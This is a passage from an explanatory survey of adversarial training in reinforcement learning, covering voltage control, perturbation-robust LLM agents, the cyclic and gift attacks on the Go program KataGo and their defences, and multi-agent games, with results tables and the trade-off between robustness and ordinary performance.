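| Training | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with extra training | 374 | 18 |
| Varied kitchens from the start | 368 | 129 |
| Supervised stage, then varied kitchens | 418 | 164 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 44 |

Without an attack, the staged method scored 12% higher than ordinary training with the same extra steps, so robustness did not reduce ordinary performance here. Wang and Liu did not test adversarial retraining without the supervised stage, so it is unclear how much that stage contributed. Agents trained on varied kitchens from the start also learned to cope with them, so the altered kitchens were not too difficult to learn.

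RADIAL had the lowest clean score and gave little protection against this attack, which makes large changes to a few numbers in the observation. RADIAL is designed to guard against small changes to all of them. An agent can therefore lose a third of its ordinary performance to a defense and gain little protection against an attack the defense wasn't designed for.

### Voltage control: a gain without an attack

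In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026), two agents trained on attacked states earned higher rewards during training than one trained on clean states. The agents controlled a simulated electricity network with 123 connection points, setting its batteries, inverters and other equipment once an hour. The reward was a sum of penalties for poor voltages, frequent switching and wasted power, so a score closer to zero was better. All three trained for 9,000 simulated days. The attacks on voltage readings began after day 1,000, with a probability of one half and a budget of 0.1.

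The advantage also appeared in tests without an attack:

| Training | No attack | FGSM attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean states | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| FGSM attacks | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 |
| PGD attacks | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 |

Without an attack, the penalties were 3% lower after FGSM training and 5% lower after PGD training. Chung and Zhang trained only one agent per method, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

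The standard agent also performed poorly without an attack, causing 650 voltage violations in 1,200 hourly steps, whereas the PGD-trained agent caused none under either attack. A well-trained standard agent should do better in normal conditions, so the comparison may mostly show that this one had not learned the task properly.

Chung and Zhang think the attacks improved exploration by exposing the agents to harder conditions, but their algorithm gives only limited support for this. As they describe it, the agent chooses its actions from the true readings, and the attack alters only the stored next state, which the agent uses to calculate its learning target. The attack therefore doesn't directly send the agent into new situations. It also doesn't directly lower the reward during training, which makes the higher training scores less surprising.

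More directly, the agent learns similar values for similar readings, which could make its learning steadier. Adding random noise to the stored readings, or having the standard agent take more random actions, would help show which explanation is right.

### Language-model agents

The pace of the disturbance matters for language models too. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 1.5 billion weights on two tasks. In WebShop it searches an online shop and buys a product that fits a description, and in ALFWorld it does household chores through text commands. The disturbances affect the model's internal calculations, not what it reads, and resemble the damage from compressing a model to make it cheaper to run. The results therefore don't show how much protecting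 a model against a malicious web page would reduce its ordinary performance.

During training, the method multiplies each internal channel (one number in the model's hidden layers) by $1 + \xi$, where $\xi$ is random noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma_c = \rho\, m\, S_c^{-1/2}.$$

The constant $\rho$ sets the overall scale, $m$ estimates how fast the model is improving, and $S_c$ measures how strongly noise in channel $c$ affects the training objective. A channel with four times the sensitivity $S_c$ gets half as much noise. Reducing noise in sensitive channels is similar to weakening an attack on the bridge, but the adjustment depends on the part of the network rather than the state.

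The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, first by the intact model and then after the removal of the 20% of channels that seemed least important:

| Noise during training | WebShop, intact | ALFWorld, intact | WebShop, channels removed | ALFWorld, channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 87.6 | 2.3 | 41.7 |
| Same random noise in every channel | 50.6 | 89.1 | 0.3 | 23.7 |
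| Noise chosen to do harm | 52.3 | 86.9 | 0.6 | 22.0 |
| Noise adjusted to sensitivity | 60.0 | 91.9 | 12.4 | 47.1 |

Adjusted noise did not reduce ordinary success on either task. Success rose by 4.3 points on ALFWorld, which is much larger than the variation between training runs, and by 3 points on WebShop, which could be chance. Each training step took 67% to 78% longer than in ordinary training.

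Performance on WebShop depended on these adjustments. The intact model's success rate fell from 60.0% to 48.8% when Wang and colleagues stopped adjusting for sensitivity, to 52.1% when they removed the factor $m$, and to 48.3% when they raised the scale $\rho$ from 0.2 to 0.3. Noise chosen to do harm made performance collapse at a scale of 0.1, so they had to reduce the scale to 0.005. Even then, the model did worse on ordinary tasks than one trained without noise.

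## Go and other two-player games: retraining an agent against opponents built to beat it

In a two-player game, an attacker can beat an agent just by making legal moves that the agent handles badly. In Go, the best-studied case, adversarial training lowered ordinary playing strength only slightly, but it protected the agent mainly against opponents it had already faced.

### Simulated fighters

Gleave and colleagues retrained the humanoid runner that kept losing to a blocker lying on the ground. One version trained only against this adversarial blocker. Another faced either the adversarial blocker or an ordinary one, chosen at random for each game. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10% against both versions.

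The runner retrained only against the adversary forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. This is called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what a network learned for an old one. Training against both opponents prevented most of the forgetting, but the runner's win rate against the ordinary blocker still fell from 52% to 43%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on features that help against ordinary opponents but are easy to manipulate, like the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described in images. They didn't retrain a runner against the ordinary blocker alone, so part of the drop may come from the retraining itself.

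The protection did not last when Gleave and colleagues trained new adversaries against both retrained runners. These adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but they tripped the runner by lying in its path, whereas the first had made it fall over without touching it. The researchers took this as a hopeful sign, since the retrained runners were no longer so easily confused by what they saw, and proposed repeating the process with many more opponents.

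### The cyclic attack

These fighters played worse than people would, so better play might have removed their weaknesses. Researchers can check this in Go, where two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any human, is trained by reinforcement learning on games against itself (self-play). Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. KataGo generally plays better with more search steps (called visits) per move. With the networks of late 2023, it needed only 64 visits per move to reach a superhuman level.

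*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attack that beats KataGo. The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would, but it plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late. This cyclic attack won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, and 72% when it used 10 million. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

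KataGo's developer, David Wu, proposed an explanation in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. The network seems to estimate whether a group is safe by a simple local method, passing counts of empty neighbouring points from stone to stone. Such a method would work in more than 99.9% of positions, so self-play puts little pressure on the network to learn a better one. Wu was a little over 70% confident in this explanation.

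Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new attackers against each defended network. An attacker plays against a frozen copy of the network and learns only from its own moves. During its search, it can query the frozen copy to predict replies, but it has no access to the weights. The frozen copy searches very little at first, and its amount of search doubles each time the attacker wins often enough, so the attacker always has some chance of winning.

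### Training on hand-built positions

KataGo's developers introduced the first defence. Since December 2022 they have started a small share of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack is under way, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. KataGo plays both sides from there and learns who wins.

This stopped the original attacker, but new ones soon succeeded. Tseng and colleagues trained two against the December 2023 network. One used a new version of the cyclic attack. The other exploited a different weakness, using what they call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Wu then added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024 KataGo resisted both, so Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic attacker against the May network.

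| KataGo network | Attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023 | Second cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Second cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Second cyclic | 4,096 | 3% |
| | Gift | 512 | 0% |
| | Third cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| | Third cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

The main difference between the third cyclic attacker and the second is that the ring is larger and longer. The third attacker started from one that already beat an earlier KataGo network, and it needed only 293 more GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one day of work by a V100 graphics processor). By then, KataGo had trained for about 18,400 GPU-days since the defence began, though almost all of that was ordinary self-play.

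A person can carry out these attacks too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the third attacker's games and then beat the December 2023 network on the third attempt, without computer help. The network was using 4,096 search steps per move.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the network and training its attacker. They started with the undefended KataGo network of 2022 and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the network trained against a frozen copy of the latest attacker until its win rate stopped rising. Then the attacker trained against a frozen copy of the improved network. (RARL, which trains robots against an opponent that pushes them, alternates in the same way.)

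To prevent forgetting, 18% of the network's games were against the attacker and 82% were self-play. The network learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the attacker, so about 90% of its training data came from ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues chose 90% after trying shares from 25% to 99%. With 80% or less ordinary data, the network often played much worse against a frozen copy of its former self. With 95% or more, it was slower to learn to resist the attacker. The share of attacker games balances ordinary performance against robustness, much as the weight $\beta$ does in TRADES.

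The network quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 search steps per move. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, probably because games against them stayed in its training data.

After the ninth round of defence, Tseng and colleagues trained one more attacker in the same series. It won 59% of games against the final network when the network used 4,096 search steps per move, and 42% when the network used 65,536, so sixteen times as much search lowered the attacker's win rate by only 17 points. The final network needs more extra search to overcome this attacker than to beat a copy of itself.

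Two other attackers, trained without access to the networks from the earlier rounds, did well only when the final network searched little. They won 81% and 91% of games when it searched 512 steps per move, but 4% and 5% when it searched 4,096. The undefended network had lost 97% of games at 4,096 steps, so the nine rounds of training did make the network harder to attack.

Every attacker in the series used a variation of the cyclic attack. The group inside the ring was very large in round 2, small in rounds 4 to 6, and a compact diamond in round 9. A person who can defend against one variation can defend against them all by capturing the inner group in time, but the network had to learn each one almost separately.

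A low win rate for one attacker does not prove that a network is robust. The last attacker beat all the networks from rounds 5, 6 and 8, even at 4,096 steps per move, although the attackers trained against them in those rounds had done badly. As with PGD on photographs, such a test gives only an upper limit on robustness, and here the limit also depends on whether the attacker's training got stuck.

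### What happened to ordinary play

Tseng and colleagues had the final network play the undefended network it came from, with 4,096 search steps per move for each. The undefended network won 66% of the games. They also estimated a gap of 107 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of $D$ points gives an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

For $D = 107$ this is 65%, which agrees well with the games.

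How large that loss looks depends on the opponent. Against its former self, the final network wins about 34% of games instead of 50%. Against people, the loss would hardly show. Tseng and colleagues put the final network at about 5,017 Elo, while the highest rating any human had reached was 3,877. With a lead of 1,140 points the formula gives a win rate of 99.9%, and with the undefended network's lead of 1,247 it also gives 99.9%. (Elo ratings this far above human level are rough estimates.)

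Training against attackers may not have caused all of this small loss. For simplicity, Tseng and colleagues switched off several features of KataGo's normal self-play, such as handicap games, and used a single set of rules. They didn't train a comparison network for the same length of time under the same settings without an attacker, so the effect of the adversarial games alone is unknown.

KataGo's own defence probably reduced its ordinary strength even less, since the defence changed well under 1% of the training games. The May 2024 network had about 40% more adversarial training than the December 2023 network and was still slightly stronger, at 3,967 Elo compared with 3,951, using 64 search steps per move. Nobody trained an identical network without the special positions, so these ratings show only that any loss was smaller than the gain from ordinary training over the same months.

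These results count against the claim that reinforcement learning agents lose the most from adversarial training. The final Go network remained far above human level after nine rounds of training, and the humanoid runner lost 9 points of its win rate when it trained against a mixture of opponents. But neither agent became fully robust, so the results don't show how much ordinary strength a Go program would have to lose to resist every attack.

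The main drawback was the computation needed to train the attackers. Over the nine rounds, this took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train the network. The last attacker alone took 1,005 GPU-days. Including the earlier training that each started from, the last attacker used 26% as much computation as the network it attacked.

### Changing the network instead

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional networks with a vision transformer and used no adversarial training. The convolutional networks' small filters might explain why they misjudged large rings, and a transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained theirs from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. With 65,536 search steps per move, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

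The original cyclic attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 search steps per move. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 steps. The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and showed no sign of shrinking as the transformer got stronger. Since a network built on a transformer also has the weakness, convolution can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a network plays only against an opponent that shares its weaknesses.

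Combining the two designs gave better results, though in a less demanding test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers and trained the network on a million games between strong human players. On 24 recorded games by the cyclic attacker, the estimated chance of a successful attack was 24%, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. Ordinary play also improved, with a win rate of 60.9% against four KataGo networks, up from 53.6%. A better design can thus improve both strength and robustness, at least against recorded attacks. Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network, however, and all three defences that Tseng and colleagues tried failed against newly trained attackers.

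In August 2026 KataGo's developers released their own transformer networks. According to *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, these play much better than the previous networks with the same amount of search. Stronger play alone is not evidence that they resist cyclic attacks, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer became more vulnerable as it became stronger.

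### Why robustness stops at familiar opponents

In principle, a Go program shouldn't have to choose between ordinary strength and robustness. Both players see the whole board, so an attacker can't make one position look like another, as it could in the two-state problem, where the agent could protect itself only by tossing a coin. The best move in a position doesn't depend on the opponent. A perfect player would therefore be robust, and would also do at least as well as any other player against strong opponents. Tseng and colleagues also say that Go has no fundamental trade-off between the two.

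Training falls short of this because it covers so few opponents. Let $W(\pi, \sigma)$ be the probability that the agent $\pi$ beats the opponent $\sigma$, and let $a_0, \dots, a_8$ be the nine attackers that the final network trained against. Then

$$\underbrace{\min_{\sigma \in \{a_0, \dots, a_8\}} W(\pi, \sigma)}_{\text{attackers met in training}} \;\ge\; \underbrace{\min_{\sigma}\, W(\pi, \sigma)}_{\text{all possible opponents}}.$$

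With enough search, the left-hand side was above 90% for the final network. The right-hand side was at most 58% at 65,536 search steps per move, because the last attacker won 42% of games against it.

The same gap is much smaller for image classifiers. PGD takes little enough compute that training can generate new attacks at every step. A new Go attacker takes hundreds of GPU-days to train, and the network then trains against a frozen copy of it. The network can learn to beat that one strategy without learning the general rule about rings.

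The network probably also loses so little in ordinary play because what it learns is so narrow. Rings of this kind almost never decide an ordinary game, so the network can learn to handle a few of them without changing how it plays otherwise. In the two-state problem, by contrast, the agent had to change what it did in the situations it ordinarily faced.

Some protection carries over to attackers that a network has not trained against. The second cyclic attacker, which trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, won only 5% of games against the final network from the nine rounds. This resistance grew over the first four rounds and then levelled off. The December 2023 network was less resistant to the last attacker from the nine rounds, which won 36% of games against it at 4,096 search steps per move.

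Tseng and colleagues conclude that a network might become fully robust if it were trained against enough different attacks, which would require a way to produce attackers with much less compute. They also suggest updating the network while attackers are still learning to beat it, so that the attackers never have a fixed target, and replacing ordinary self-play with methods that train against a varied population of opponents.

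### Games with more than two sides, or with shared goals

Retraining has also failed against new attackers in the video game StarCraft II. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker controls characters that belong to neither side. Simple adversarial retraining gave the victims little protection. The researchers also tried PATROL, a retraining method designed for contests between two players with opposite goals. Its protection collapsed when they retrained the attackers and changed their density.

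In games where players share a goal, a useful opponent is hard even to define. If two agents have to cook a meal together, a partner who wants a low score can refuse to help, and no amount of training will let the other agent succeed. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) adapts adversarial training to such games. One of its methods searches for partners with whom the victim does badly but another agent does well, so the victim could have avoided every failure the method finds. Another trains a whole group of agents together, finding and repairing their weaknesses during training. This avoids the long wait for each new attacker that held back the work on Go.
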